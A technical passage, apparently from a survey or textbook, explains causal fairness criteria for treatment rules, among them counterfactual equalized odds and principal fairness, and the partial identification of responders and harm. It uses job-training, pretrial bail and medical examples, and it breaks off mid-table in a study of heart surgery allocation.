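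*FairITR* (2026) applies the criterion to choices among several treatments. It measures unfairness by the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the groups' treatment rates. Suppose an office sends 30% of group A and 10% of group B to a course, gives coaching to 20% of A and 40% of B, and offers nothing to the remaining half of each group. The distance is (0.2 + 0.2 + 0)/2 = 0.2, which means that a fifth of one group would have to switch options to match the other, even though the office helps the same share of both.

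*Double Fairness Policy Learning* (Bian, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the weaker requirement that people with the same recorded features have the same chance of treatment, whatever their group. The office can meet it by ignoring group membership, but the groups' overall treatment rates may still be very different.

Equal treatment rates are hard to defend when the groups differ in the share of members who could benefit. If a disease is half as common in one group as in the other, giving the drug to equal shares of both means treating healthy people or leaving sick people untreated.

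### Equal treatment for equal need

Counterfactual equalized odds compares people who would have fared alike without treatment. With Y equal to 1 for a good outcome and 0 for a bad one, the condition is:

$$P(D = 1 \mid Y(0) = y, G = a) = P(D = 1 \mid Y(0) = y, G = b) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

One fairness criterion requires that both groups have the same chance of receiving help among people who would fail without it, and also among people who would succeed without it. Coston and colleagues proposed this criterion for risk scores. In *Fairness in Risk Assessment Instruments*, Mishler, Kennedy and Chouldechova (2021) argue that decisions will also come close to meeting it if staff rely mainly on the score. They prefer it to calibration because a calibrated score offers no such assurance. They also allow a small gap between the groups, since exact equality can make a tool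 too inaccurate to use.

The criterion measures need by Y(0), the outcome without help, because the recorded outcome already reflects past help. Coston and colleagues illustrate this with a school whose tutoring clashes with girls' sports practice, so only boys attend, and everyone who gets a tutor passes. A tool that perfectly predicts who would fail without a tutor will seem to raise more false alarms about boys, because some of the boys it flagged were tutored and passed. An auditor who relied on exam results would wrongly conclude that the tool was unfair to boys.

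The researchers tested how much this matters by simulating 100,000 people in two groups of about equal size. Without treatment, 40% of each group would have had a bad outcome, and treatment reduced that risk by 90%. The groups differed only in how many people had been treated, 71% in one and 40% in the other. A model scored each person's risk without treatment between 0 and 1. The researchers then applied a standard correction that equalises the groups' error rates, as measured by recorded outcomes.

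The table shows how far the average score fell short of 1 among people who had the bad outcome. A larger figure means the model underestimated their risk more.

| Average shortfall in the risk score | Group treated at 71% | Group treated at 40% |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes, before correction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Recorded outcomes, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Outcomes without treatment, before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
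| Outcomes without treatment, after correction | 0.58 | 0.64 |

Before the correction, the model predicted what would happen without treatment equally accurately for both groups. The correction removed a gap of 0.02 between the groups when measured on recorded outcomes, but created a gap of 0.06 when measured on outcomes without treatment. It made the scores less accurate for both groups, and more so for the group that had received less treatment, which would then appear to need even less treatment.

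The harm can also fall on a group that used to receive more help. In a simulation by Mishler and colleagues, 40% of minority students and 20% of majority students would fail without a tutor. Teachers had given a tutor to 60% of the minority students in need and 40% of the majority students in need. Their decisions were then replaced by a tool that was equally accurate for both groups when judged against recorded results. Because the tool tracked those results, it tended to rate students as low-risk if they had passed only because they had a tutor. If tutoring prevents 80% of students in need from failing, the study's figures imply that the tool would identify 46% of the minority students in need and 58% of the majority students in need, so fewer minority students in need would get a tutor than before.

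Coston and colleagues found the same kind of misjudgement in real data from over 30,000 calls to a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. After each call, staff decide whether to investigate the family. The researchers trained one model on all calls to predict whether someone would call about the child again within six months. They trained a second model only on calls that staff had not investigated, so that it would predict the risk of another call if staff did not investigate.

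The first model looked better when judged by recorded outcomes, and the second appeared poorly calibrated by race. Staff had investigated calls about Black families more often, and investigations reduced the risk of another call. The researchers used a doubly robust method to estimate what would have happened without investigations. Against these estimates, the second model was well calibrated for Black and white families, while the first underestimated the risk for both.

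The researchers also checked how well each model identified children whom the authorities later removed from their homes. The half of calls that the first model scored highest included only slightly more than half of these children, compared with 73% for the second model. This check is imperfect because removals partly reflect the judgement of the same agency. The estimates of risk without an investigation also assume no hidden confounding. Even so, the second model did better in both comparisons, although it had looked worse on recorded outcomes.

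The main objection to counterfactual equalized odds is that needing treatment differs from benefiting from it. The criterion puts people who would have a bad outcome with or without treatment in the same category as those for whom treatment would prevent one. A rule could therefore treat the same share of people in this category in both groups, yet select mostly people who would benefit in one group and mostly people who would not in the other.

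### Equal treatment for equal benefit

One way to take benefit into account is to require that responders have the same chance of treatment in each group:

$$P(D = 1 \mid Y(0) = 0, Y(1) = 1, G = a) = P(D = 1 \mid Y(0) = 0, Y(1) = 1, G = b)$$

Responders have the most obvious claim to treatment because they would fail without it and succeed with it. But the criterion doesn't cover anyone else, so a hospital could satisfy it by operating on 90% of the responders in each group and still perform far more needless operations on one group than on the other.

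Imai and Jiang (2020), in *Principal Fairness for Human and Algorithmic Decision-Making*, extend the requirement to everyone. Their criterion, principal fairness, sorts people by both potential outcomes and requires equal treatment rates within each of the four resulting types:

$$P(D = 1 \mid Y(0), Y(1), G) = P(D = 1 \mid Y(0), Y(1))$$

In their example, a judge decides whether to detain people after an arrest. The outcome is whether the person commits a new crime before the case ends, which some people might do even in detention. The table gives the number of people in each group and the percentage the judge detains.

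| Type of person | Group A | Group B | Detained in each group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offends either way | 150 | 100 | 80% |
| Offends only if released | 140 | 160 | 50% |
| Offends only if detained | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| Never offends | 150 | 200 | 20% |

The judge treats people of the same type alike, so principal fairness holds, but counterfactual equalized odds does not. Among people who would offend if released, the judge detains 66% of group A and 62% of group B, because a larger share of those in group A would offend whether or not they were detained. The overall detention rates also differ, at 50% and 44%. Imai and Jiang prove that if each of the four types made up the same share of both groups, principal fairness would guarantee both counterfactual equalized odds and equal overall detention rates.

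Principal fairness takes these differences between groups as given, even if injustice caused them. Imai and Jiang acknowledge that racial discrimination can affect people's circumstances, which in turn can affect which type they belong to. A rule can be fair for one outcome and unfair for another, such as whether detention makes people lose their jobs. Nobody observes which type a person belongs to, so an analyst needs further assumptions to determine whether the criterion holds.

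Principal fairness can also conflict with counterfactual fairness. Imai and Jiang construct a population in which high values of a feature X are more common in one group, although group membership doesn't cause X, and the types are equally common in both groups. A rule with a cutoff of 0.8 for that group and 0.4 for the other treats 36% of every type in each group. It meets principal fairness but fails counterfactual fairness, because a person with X = 0.6 would receive a different decision in the other group. A common cutoff of 0.4 meets counterfactual fairness because it ignores group membership, but it fails principal fairness because it treats 84% of the first group and 36% of the second.

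Nilforoshan and colleagues object to both principal fairness and counterfactual equalized odds. They consider decision-makers who agree on which members of each group are the best candidates but differ in how much they value diversity. For almost any population, if a rule meets either criterion, all of these decision-makers would prefer some other rule with the same number of places. In their simulated college, for example, a different admissions policy would produce both more graduates and a more diverse class. The argument is weaker for someone who thinks that people with the same potential outcomes deserve equal treatment, whatever the effect on graduation numbers and diversity.

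### Criteria for results

The last group of criteria concerns how people fare once the office has applied the rule. The average outcome in group g is:

$$V_g = E[D \cdot Y(1) + (1 - D) \cdot Y(0) \mid G = g]$$

Frauen and colleagues define two versions of value fairness. Envy-free fairness limits the gap between any two groups' average outcomes to a chosen amount α. Max-min fairness requires the decision rule that maximizes the worst-off group's average outcome.

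Results matter because equal treatment may not help people equally. Bian and colleagues give the example of a training programme that admits all groups at the same rate but loses some participants because they lack transport or have to care for relatives. In data from an entrepreneurship course, they found that one demographic group was nearly 20% less likely than another to secure an internship.

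Average outcomes also depend on factors the treatment can't change. There may be no treatment rule that equalises them across groups, or the only way to equalise them may be to withhold treatment from the better-off group. Max-min fairness avoids the second problem, because withholding treatment from the better-off group doesn't improve outcomes for the worse-off group.

But max-min fairness often adds nothing to maximizing the overall result. Frauen and colleagues prove that when rules can use group membership and have no other restrictions, at least one rule that produces the best overall result also meets the max-min criterion. Treating everyone who would gain is best for each group, including the worst-off one. The criterion matters only when the groups' interests conflict, for example because places are limited or the rule must treat both groups at the same rate.

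### A rule that makes no mistakes

Even a perfect decision rule can satisfy one fairness criterion and violate another. Suppose an office knows exactly how each applicant would fare with and without a training course, and the course would harm no one.

| Type of applicant | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Finds work either way | 30% | 50% |
| Responder: finds work only with the course | 50% | 20% |
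| Does not find work either way | 20% | 30% |

The office trains every responder, meaning everyone who would gain from the course, and nobody else.

| Criterion | Group A | Group B | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment rates | 50% | 20% | no |
| Counterfactual equalized odds: share trained among those who would fail without the course | 50/70 = 71% | 20/50 = 40% | no |
| Equal treatment of responders | 100% | 100% | yes |
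| Equal average outcomes: share who find work | 80% | 70% | no |

Principal fairness also holds, because in both groups the office trains all responders and no one else. So does max-min fairness, since no rule could raise group B's result above 70%. The office's predictions are exact, so they satisfy equal error and calibration, but they are not independent of group. Whether the rule is counterfactually fair depends on why the groups differ, which the table doesn't show.

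Meeting the other criteria would make the rule worse. To train half of each group, the office would have to send an extra 30% of group B on a course that does nothing for them, or turn away responders in group A. To meet counterfactual equalized odds by training more of group B, it would have to include about half of those who won't find work either way. It could equalise the results only by refusing the course to a fifth of group A's responders.

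The rule's failures can still be informative. If 30% of group B can't find work even with the course because employers discriminate against them, the gap in results points to a real injustice. The office would need a different programme to address it, since changing who takes this course can't help.

### Choosing a criterion for a given use

Suppose 1,000 people from each of these groups apply. In total, 700 of them are responders, but the office has only 350 places. Each of the following rules gives every place to a responder and leads to 350 extra jobs.

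| Rule | Places for A and B | Responders trained in A and B | Share who find work in A and B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment rates | 175 and 175 | 35% and 87.5% | 47.5% and 67.5% |
| Equal treatment of responders | 250 and 100 | 50% and 50% | 55% and 60% |
| Max-min fairness | 275 and 75 | 55% and 37.5% | 57.5% and 57.5% |

Equal treatment of responders is a reasonable default here because it gives people who would gain equally the same chance of a place. An office that wants to help the worse-off group has a reason to prefer max-min fairness, but it must justify giving responders in group B a lower chance. Equal rates suit this case badly because they leave group A, which would do worse without help, 20 points behind. They make more sense when everyone would gain about the same amount, or when one group's records are so distorted that its predicted effects are unreliable.

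A burdensome treatment, such as an operation with serious side effects, can harm people who didn't need it. Treating responders equally is then not enough, because one group might undergo many more needless operations. Principal fairness also covers the people who didn't need the treatment. Counterfactual equalized odds fits better when an authority must act on danger whether or not its action will succeed. For example, Mishler and colleagues note that child-protection staff must investigate when a child appears to be in danger, regardless of their chances of preventing the harm.

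When a doctor combines a predicted effect with other knowledge about the patient, calibration within groups matters most, because the number needs to mean the same thing for every group. Calibrated predictions can still fail to distinguish between patients, so the developers should also report how well the model separates patients who benefit more from those who benefit less in each group. Otherwise, a doctor who sees a prediction of six points for every patient in group B could conclude that they would all benefit equally.

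## Can these criteria be measured when each person's other outcome is never seen?

To check whether a rule treats responders equally, an employment office would need to know what share of each group's responders it trains. But it can never tell who the responders are, because it sees each person's outcome either with the course or without it, never both. Some fairness criteria avoid this problem because they depend only on averages, which the office can estimate from different people. Others depend on both outcomes of the same person, and even a randomised trial shows only one of them.

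### Which criteria need both outcomes

Suppose the two halves of a group of 1,000 applicants have different work histories. In the first half, 40% would find work without a training course and 70% with it. In the second half, the figures are 40% and 50%. The office trains everyone in the first half and nobody in the second.

If overlap holds and there is no hidden confounding, the office can learn these four percentages from past records and use them to calculate some criteria. Under the rule, 350 people in the first half and 200 in the second find work, so the group's average outcome is 55%. Without the course, 300 people in each half would fail to find work. Under the rule, the office therefore trains half of those who would otherwise fail, and this share is one of the figures that counterfactual equalized odds compares between groups.

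We can't tell from the percentages how many responders the rule trains. The course adds 150 jobs in the first half, which could mean 150 responders and nobody harmed, or 300 responders and 150 other people who miss out on a job they would have found without the course.

| What the criterion requires | Criteria |
|---|---|
| Only each person's group and the decisions or predictions | Equal treatment rates; predictions independent of group |
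| Averages of Y(0) or Y(1) among similar people | Average prediction equal to the GATE; calibration within groups; equal error; counterfactual equalized odds; equal average outcomes; max-min fairness |
| Both outcomes of the same person | Equal treatment of responders; principal fairness |
| A causal model of how group membership shapes features | Counterfactual fairness |

Equal error compares predictions with the conditional average treatment effect (CATE), so measuring it requires only averages. Comparing predictions with each person's actual effect would require both of that person's outcomes.

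### The share of responders who are treated

Kallus and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Disparate Impacts of Personalized Interventions*, distinguish responders from anti-responders, who have the good outcome only if untreated, and non-responders, whose outcome is the same either way. Let p₀₁ be the share of responders among people with features x, where the first digit stands for Y(0) and the second for Y(1). The share of anti-responders is then p₁₀, and p₀₀ and p₁₁ are the two kinds of non-responder. The data supply only two averages:

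$$p_{10} + p_{11} = \mu_0(x), \qquad p_{01} + p_{11} = \mu_1(x)$$

The four shares must also add up to 1, giving three equations for four unknowns. Adding ten percentage points to both p₀₁ and p₁₀, and subtracting ten from both p₀₀ and p₁₁, leaves all three equations true. The same data are therefore consistent with different numbers of responders and different shares of responders treated by the rule. Since this can happen in one group and not the other, the gap between groups is not identifiable either.

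The ambiguity disappears if treatment never harms anyone. In that case p₁₀ is zero, and the CATE, which always equals p₀₁ − p₁₀, is simply the share of responders. The share of group g's responders whom the rule treats is then:

$$P(D = 1 \mid Y(0) = 0, Y(1) = 1, G = g) = \frac{E[\tau(X) \mid D = 1, G = g]\; P(D = 1 \mid G = g)}{E[\tau(X) \mid G = g]}$$

In the example, this is (0.3 × 0.5)/0.2, or 75%.

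Kallus and Zhou consider the no-harm assumption reasonable for services that give people something extra, such as job training. But a course could keep someone from getting a job by taking up time they would have spent applying for work. A negative CATE would show that the assumption is false, but it could be false even if every CATE were positive.

If the course may harm people, the same percentages allow very different answers. In the trained half, at most 150 people can be anti-responders, because only 150 would fail to find work with the course. In the untrained half, the limit is 200, because only 200 would find work without it. Each additional anti-responder implies an additional responder, since the difference between the number of responders and the number of anti-responders is fixed.

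| Whom the course would harm | Responders in the trained half | Responders in the untrained half | Share of responders trained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 150 | 50 | 75% |
| As many as possible in the untrained half, nobody in the other | 150 | 250 | 37.5% |
| As many as possible in the trained half, nobody in the other | 300 | 50 | 86% |

An analyst who thinks that harm is possible but rare can set a limit B on the share of anti-responders among people with any given features. The largest share that both the limit and the data allow is h(x) = min{B, μ₀(x), 1 − μ₁(x)}. Let r₁ be the share of the group that the rule treats, and τ₁ and h₁ the averages of τ(x) and h(x) among those people. Let r₀, τ₀ and h₀ be the same quantities for the people whom the rule leaves untreated. Kallus and Zhou prove that the share of responders treated lies in this range:

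$$\frac{r_1\tau_1}{r_1\tau_1 + r_0(\tau_0 + h_0)} \;\le\; P(D = 1 \mid \text{responder}) \;\le\; \frac{r_1(\tau_1 + h_1)}{r_1(\tau_1 + h_1) + r_0\tau_0}$$

The range is sharp, meaning nobody can narrow it without more data or assumptions. In the example, it runs from 37.5% to 86% with no limit on harm, and from 67% to 78% with a limit of 5%.

Suppose a second group had the same four percentages and the office applied the same rule. With no limit on harm, responders in one group could be up to 48 percentage points more likely to get a place than responders in the other. With the 5% limit, the gap could be at most 11 points. Kallus and Zhou recommend calculating the gap for several limits. If even the smallest possible gap is above zero, there is strong evidence of a disparity.

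Kallus and Zhou applied the method to a randomised trial in France that assigned about 7,950 job-seekers to either a publicly run training programme or a control group. Assignment to the programme had an average effect of 2.3 percentage points. They trained a causal forest on half of the data, estimated the fairness measures on the other half, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. The features they list include education, previous salary and region, but not age, gender or nationality.

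When places went to the people with the largest predicted effects, older responders were up to 10 percentage points less likely to get one than responders under 26. The forest was also more likely to rank a young non-responder above an older responder than to rank an older non-responder above a young responder. Responders' chances differed little, if at all, by gender or nationality. Among non-responders, women appeared less likely than others to get a place.

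These comparisons concern very few people. If the programme harmed nobody, fewer than 200 participants (about 2.3%) were responders. If it harmed another 2.3%, the number of responders would double, so the ranges widen quickly as the limit on harm rises. The analysis also ignored differences between regions in the probability of assignment. The age gap is a good reason to investigate further, but its size is uncertain.

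### Principal fairness in a pretrial experiment

Principal fairness is harder to measure than equal treatment of responders because the analyst must compare treatment rates for every type of person. Imai, Jiang and colleagues attempted this comparison in Dane County, Wisconsin, in *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020). After an arrest there, a judge either releases the person on a signed promise to return to court or requires a cash deposit. The experiment tested how the Public Safety Assessment affected these decisions. This tool scores the risk that a person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a new violent crime. The judge saw the scores only in even-numbered cases. The preliminary data covered 1,891 cases.

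The experiment randomised access to the scores but not the judge's decision, which is the treatment that defines each person's type. Imai and colleagues therefore also assumed that the scores affected arrestees only through the judge's decision, that a harsher decision never caused anyone to offend, and that the records contained every confounder.

The assumption about harsher decisions rules out people who would offend only if detained. Suppose that among arrestees with the same features, 30% of those released and 10% of those detained commit a new crime. Then 10% are "risky" and would offend either way, 20% are "preventable" and would offend only if released, and 70% are "safe". Nobody knows which arrestee belongs to which type, so each one counts as 0.7 of a safe case, 0.2 of a preventable case and 0.1 of a risky case. Writing e_r(X) for the share of type r among people with features X,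 the analyst can calculate how often the judge makes the harsher decision for that type in each group:

$$P(D = 1 \mid \text{type } r, G = g) = \frac{E[e_r(X)\, D \mid G = g]}{E[e_r(X) \mid G = g]}$$

Imai and colleagues extended this approach to distinguish deposits below $1,000 from larger ones. For missed court dates, they estimated that 67% of arrestees were safe and 20% risky. Another 6% would appear in court if the judge required a small deposit, and 7% only if the deposit was large.

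Without the scores, the judge seemed more likely to require cash from men than from women of the same type. Access to the scores appeared to widen this gap. The change was clearest for violent crime, where it was statistically significant for every type except safe arrestees. The scores had no statistically significant effect on the difference between white and non-white men. The data included only 400 women, too few to compare by race.

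The result for gender is tentative. Only 109 cases led to a new violent crime, and very few of those involved women. The judge also had information that the records lacked, such as a police officer's account of the incident and sometimes details of the arrestee's job and family. If this information both influenced the decision and predicted behaviour, the estimated types are wrong. Imai and colleagues tested how much this could matter by assuming correlations of up to 0.3 between the unexplained parts of the judge's decision and the arrestee's risk. The estimated effects of the scores on the judge's decisions stayed broadly similar, but the estimates for women became much less certain.

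### How many people a treatment could harm

The number of people whom a treatment harms is as uncertain as the number of responders. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, derives the sharp limits on the share of people who would have the good outcome only without treatment:

$$E[\max\{-\tau(X), 0\}] \;\le\; P(Y(0) = 1, Y(1) = 0) \;\le\; E[\min\{\mu_0(X), 1 - \mu_1(X)\}]$$

The lower limit on the share of people harmed is above zero only if the CATE is negative for some people. If a treatment raises the success rate by 20 points in one half of a group and lowers it by 10 points in the other, its average effect is +5 points, but it harms at least 5% of the group.

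In the training example, the course could harm anywhere from none to 35% of the group. Without the work histories, an analyst would know only that the course raises the group's overall job rate from 40% to 60%, so the upper limit would be 40%. Better records narrow the range, so an auditor can rule out less harm in a group whose files contain little useful information. The exact share is identifiable only if, for almost everyone, their features determine at least one of the two outcomes, with treatment or without it.

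Even the rule with the best total outcome may harm people. In the example, training everyone produces the most jobs, because the course has a positive average effect in both halves. But the data are consistent with anywhere from none to 35% of the group missing out on a job they would have had without the course. Kallus also provides a way to estimate these limits from a sample. It is designed so that poorly fitted outcome models tend to make the range too wide instead of excluding the true value.

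### Whether unseen harm should guide decisions

Researchers disagree about whether decision-makers should use quantities that depend on both potential outcomes. Koch and Imai (2025), in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss*, defend using them with the example of bail. A judge must prevent crime without needlessly burdening people who would have behaved well anyway, so the quality of a decision depends on what would have happened under the alternative.

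Mueller and Pearl (2022), in *Personalized Decision Making*, argue that doctors should consider the probabilities of benefit and harm as well as the average effect. In their hypothetical randomised trial of men with a deadly disease, 49% survive with a drug and 21% without it. The drug helps on average, but the trial results are consistent with it harming anywhere from 0% to 21% of men.

In records of men who chose for themselves whether to take the drug, 70% took it, and 70% of those who took it survived. These survivors make up 49% of all men. In the trial, 49% of men given the drug survived, so the 30% who avoided it would all have died if they had taken it. But 70% of them survived without it, so the drug would kill 21% of all men.

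In *Rejoinder to "Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine"* (2024), Sarvet and Stensrud reply that doctors can reach the same conclusion from averages by treating a patient's own preference as another feature. Among men who would avoid the drug, it lowers the survival rate by 70 percentage points, so doctors should not give it to them. Sarvet and Stensrud prove that whenever trial and observational data can properly be combined, the two approaches detect harm in exactly the same cases.

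People can agree on whether a treatment harms anyone and still disagree about whether to use it. Suppose a drug would save 15 of every 100 patients and kill ten others. A doctor who wants to minimise deaths will prescribe it, but one who considers causing a death three times as bad as failing to prevent one will not, because the ten deaths it causes count as 30 against the 15 it prevents. Without the drug, five more of every 100 patients will die. Sarvet and Stensrud (2023), in *Perspectives on 'harm' in personalized medicine*, point out that decisions based on such weights generally lead to more deaths. Supporters of the weights can answer that they knowingly accept the extra deaths, as many people do when they distinguish between killing and letting die.

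The objection that nobody can check the results is harder to answer. Dawid and Senn (2023), in *Personalised Decision-Making without Counterfactuals*, note that a patient's individual effect stays unknown even after treatment. A hospital can count deaths under two policies, but it can't count the patients who died but would have lived without the drug. When the data give only a range for harm, the decision may also depend on how the analyst handles the uncertainty, for example by minimising the worst possible regret or maximising the worst possible result.

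With three or more options, minimising harm can even produce a circular ranking. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, construct an example with three ways of managing latent tuberculosis, an infection without active disease:

| Option | Worse outcome | Better outcome |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 1/6 die | 5/6 still have latent tuberculosis |
| Strong antibiotics | 1/2 develop extensively drug-resistant tuberculosis | 1/2 are cured, with side effects |
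| Weak antibiotics | 5/6 develop tuberculosis resistant to several drugs | 1/6 are cured without side effects |

At least half of patients would do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half would do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two thirds would do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Comparing average utilities can't produce a circular ranking like this, because each option has a single average.

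Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*, criticise giving extra weight to harm even when there are only two options. Someone who must choose between a gun that kills with probability 1/6 and one that kills with probability 1/7 should choose the second. But suppose a rule gives half as much credit for choosing the second gun when only the first would have killed as for choosing the first when only the second would have killed. If the two outcomes are independent, the first gun scores 5/6 × 1/7 = 5/42 and the second scores 1/2 × 1/6 × 6/7 = 3/42, so the rule recommends the more dangerous gun.

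Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026), in *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, apply the same numbers to bail. Suppose 1/6 of arrestees would be rearrested after release and 1/7 if the judge required cash. Requiring cash would prevent rearrest for 14% but cause it for 12%, and a judge who gives extra weight to harm caused by the state could reasonably prefer release. Koch and colleagues also prove that such preferences satisfy the standard axioms of rational choice if people rank combinations of both potential outcomes, though the preferences can appear circular to someone who looks only at the outcomes that occur. In *The Application Matters* (2026), a follow-up blog post, Gelman's co-author accepts that the recommendation may make sense in another setting, but warns that people who don't really hold such preferences can make nonsensical decisions.

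The proof shows that giving extra weight to harm can be consistent, but it doesn't make the harm measurable. According to Koch and colleagues, the data determine the expected value of a decision only if its utility is additive, meaning it is a sum of separate values, one for each potential outcome. A utility that simply counts a death caused more heavily than a death prevented isn't additive.

*Probabilities of Causation in Nondeterministic Causal Models* (Watson and Beckers, 2026) shows that a range can still be enough for a decision. The average effect equals the probability of benefit minus the probability of harm, so a doctor who counts harm three times as heavily as benefit should treat if the probability of harm is below half the average effect. For a drug that raises the recovery rate from 21% to 49% in a trial, that threshold is 14%. The trial data alone limit the probability of harm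 to at most 21%, and adding one hypothetical set of observational data lowers the limit to 16%, which still leaves the decision open. If the doctor also assumes that the drug never lowers a patient's chance of recovery, the limit falls to 11.5%, which justifies treatment.

The last assumption is weaker than assuming that the drug harms nobody, because it allows for chance. Suppose a patient has a 50% chance of recovery with or without a useless drug, and the two outcomes are independent. There is a 25% chance that the patient would recover without the drug but not with it, which the formula counts as harm. Watson and Beckers suggest taking this into account when choosing how heavily to weigh harm. The definition of a responder has the same problem, since the useless drug would also appear to help this patient 25% of the time.

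Equal treatment of responders and principal fairness depend on the same unseen pairs of outcomes, so someone who objects to using those pairs in medical decisions has reason to reject both criteria. Counterfactual equalized odds and comparisons of average outcomes don't depend on these pairs. An auditor who prefers a criterion based on responders should report the range of possible gaps and explain any assumption that narrows it.

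### When hidden confounding makes the averages uncertain

If there may be hidden confounders, observational records don't determine even the averages. Suppose half of a group took a course in the past and 70% of them found work, compared with 40% of those who didn't take it. Anywhere from none to all of the untrained half might have found work if they had taken the course, so the average of Y(1) for the whole group lies between 35% and 85%. By the same reasoning, the average of Y(0) lies between 20% and 70%. The course's average effect could therefore be anywhere from −35 to +65 percentage points.

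The ranges depend on how much of the group was treated. If only 10% had taken the course, with the same job rates, the average of Y(0) would lie between 36% and 46%, and the average of Y(1) between 7% and 97%. An auditor could then estimate fairly well how many people in the group need help, but would know almost nothing about how they would do with it. In a group that institutions have rarely treated, criteria based on Y(0) are therefore easier to check than criteria based on results.

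Such ranges can be wide in practice, as the pretrial experiment shows. Imai and colleagues' formulas allow for hidden confounding but still assume that harsher decisions never cause crime. Applied to their counts of new crimes, the formulas imply that between 28% and 47% of arrestees would offend if the judge released everyone on a promise, and between 6% and 27% if everyone had to pay a deposit. Requiring a deposit could therefore lower the rate by anywhere from about 1 to about 41 percentage points. If hidden confounding is possible, the experiment can still show whether the scores made decisions harsher or more lenient for each type of arrestee, but it gives only a range for the size of the change.

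Analysts can narrow these ranges by assuming that hidden confounding is weak. Watson and Beckers limit how far a hidden factor can move anyone's chance of treatment away from the overall treatment rate. They tested this on partly simulated data based on a Michigan trial of a job-search programme, with participants' earlier depression as the hidden factor. The correct limit was about 1.25 percentage points. Using this limit with known trial averages narrowed the ranges for the probabilities that depend on both outcomes by about 40%. Outside a simulation, nobody knows the correct limit, and one that is too low can produce a range that excludes the true value. Watson and Beckers therefore suggest reporting results for several limits.

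## What can be checked in the data before a model is trained?

An analyst can detect some flaws in the records before training an effect model. The first checks require little more than counting. Later ones need preliminary models of who received treatment and what their outcomes were, along with assumptions that the analyst can't confirm from the records.

### Group sizes and overlap

The analyst first counts the treated and untreated people in each group and compares each group's share of the records with its share of the people the model will serve. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *A scoping review and evidence gap analysis of clinical AI fairness*, reviewed 467 studies and found that researchers often measured bias in data by how unevenly it covered different outcomes and how few minority members it contained. For an effect model, every group must also contain treated and untreated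 people who resemble each other.

Suppose an office has records of 100 people from each of two groups, and half of each group took a training course. In group A, a lottery decided who got a place. In group B, caseworkers trained 45 of the 50 people under 30 and only five of the 50 older people. Although both groups have the same number of trained people, their propensities, or chances of being trained, differ. Everyone in group A had a 50% chance, while in group B the chance was 90% for people under 30 and 10% for older people.

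The effective sample size expresses this difference as a number of people. To estimate how all of group B would do with the course, the analyst gives each trained person a weight w of 1 divided by their propensity, so that the few older people who took the course also represent those who didn't. The effective sample size is:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

The 45 younger people each get a weight of 1/0.9 = 1.11, and the five older people each get 1/0.1 = 10. The weights add up to 100 and their squares to 556, so the effective sample size is 100²/556 = 18. The 50 trained people in group B therefore provide about as much information as 18 people with equal weights. In group A all the weights are equal, so the effective sample size is 50. The effective sample sizes for untrained people are the same. With an outcome such as finding work, the standard error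 of the average effect is about 17 percentage points in group B and 10 in group A.

The analyst can also adjust the weights to match the people the office will serve. If 80% of group B's future applicants are over 30, the effective number of trained people falls from 18 to eight, because five of them carry 80% of the weight.

A small effective sample size is a clear warning, but a large one can be misleading. If caseworkers had trained all 50 younger people in group B and none of the older ones, every trained person would have a weight of 1. The effective sample size would be 50, even though the records would contain no evidence of how the course affects older people in that group. The analyst therefore has to check the propensities of everyone in the group, including untreated people. These propensities must come from a model that lets the relationship between age and treatment differ by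 group, because a pooled model can hide the lack of trained older people in group B. Neither check detects hidden confounding.

### Missing and wrong records

Next, the analyst calculates how often each feature and outcome is missing, separately for treated and untreated members of each group. In the earlier example of a follow-up letter, everyone replied except 44% of the untrained people in group B. A table of reply rates would show this gap, and the analyst could then work out how much it might affect the estimate. Of 1,000 untrained people in group B, 320 reported having a job, 240 reported having none and 440 didn't reply, so the true job rate could be anywhere from 32% to 76%. Since 50% of trained people found work, the course's effect could be between −26 and +18 percentage points.

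Wrong entries are harder to find because they leave no blanks. The payroll register in an earlier example listed 95% of group A's jobs but only 65% of group B's, and both groups' files would look complete. The office could phone a random sample of trained people whom the register lists as unemployed. If half of all trained people have jobs and the register wrongly lists 5% of those without one as employed, about 5 in 100 calls to group A would reach someone with a job, compared with 27 in 100 calls to group B. The office should also phone untrained people, because errors that differ by treatment can reverse the estimated effect.

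Many analysts cannot make such judgments. Two thirds of the studies that Liu and colleagues reviewed used only public datasets, which other people had collected. They also found that the causes of bias mostly remained unclear, largely because researchers paid too little attention to the setting the data came from.

### Whether past treatment was unequal

A difference in treatment rates between groups doesn't prove that past decisions were unfair, because the groups may have differed in how ill they were or how much treatment would help them. Zhang, Richter and colleagues (2022), in *Causal Fairness Assessment of Treatment Allocation with Electronic Health Records*, tried to separate these explanations for patients with coronary artery disease, a narrowing of the arteries that supply the heart. Doctors can treat it with bypass surgery or with a less invasive procedure that widens the artery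 from inside, usually with a small tube called a stent. Earlier studies had found that women and members of racial minorities were less likely to have surgery, but these studies often hadn't fully accounted for how severe the disease was.

The researchers used records of 21,213 patients from a New York hospital network, of whom 6,077 had surgery and 15,136 had the less invasive procedure, here called stenting. The outcome was a heart attack within a year. They tested for principal fairness, which requires that patients who would respond the same way have the same chance of surgery.

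Measuring principal fairness usually involves assuming that the treatment never harms anyone. Zhang and colleagues thought this unrealistic in medicine and instead assumed that, among patients with the same recorded features, the outcome after surgery is independent of the outcome after stenting. Suppose 30% of such patients would have a heart attack after stenting and 20% after surgery. If the outcomes are independent, surgery would prevent a heart attack for 0.3 × 0.8 = 24% of them and cause one for 0.7 × 0.2 = 14%. If surgery never caused a heart attack, it would prevent one for only 10%, and it is impossible to tell from data which figure is right.

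The researchers fitted one model of heart-attack risk for each procedure and another for the chance of having surgery. They used these to estimate how likely each patient was to belong to each of four types, and then how often patients of each type had surgery:

| When the patient would have a heart attack | Men | Women | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
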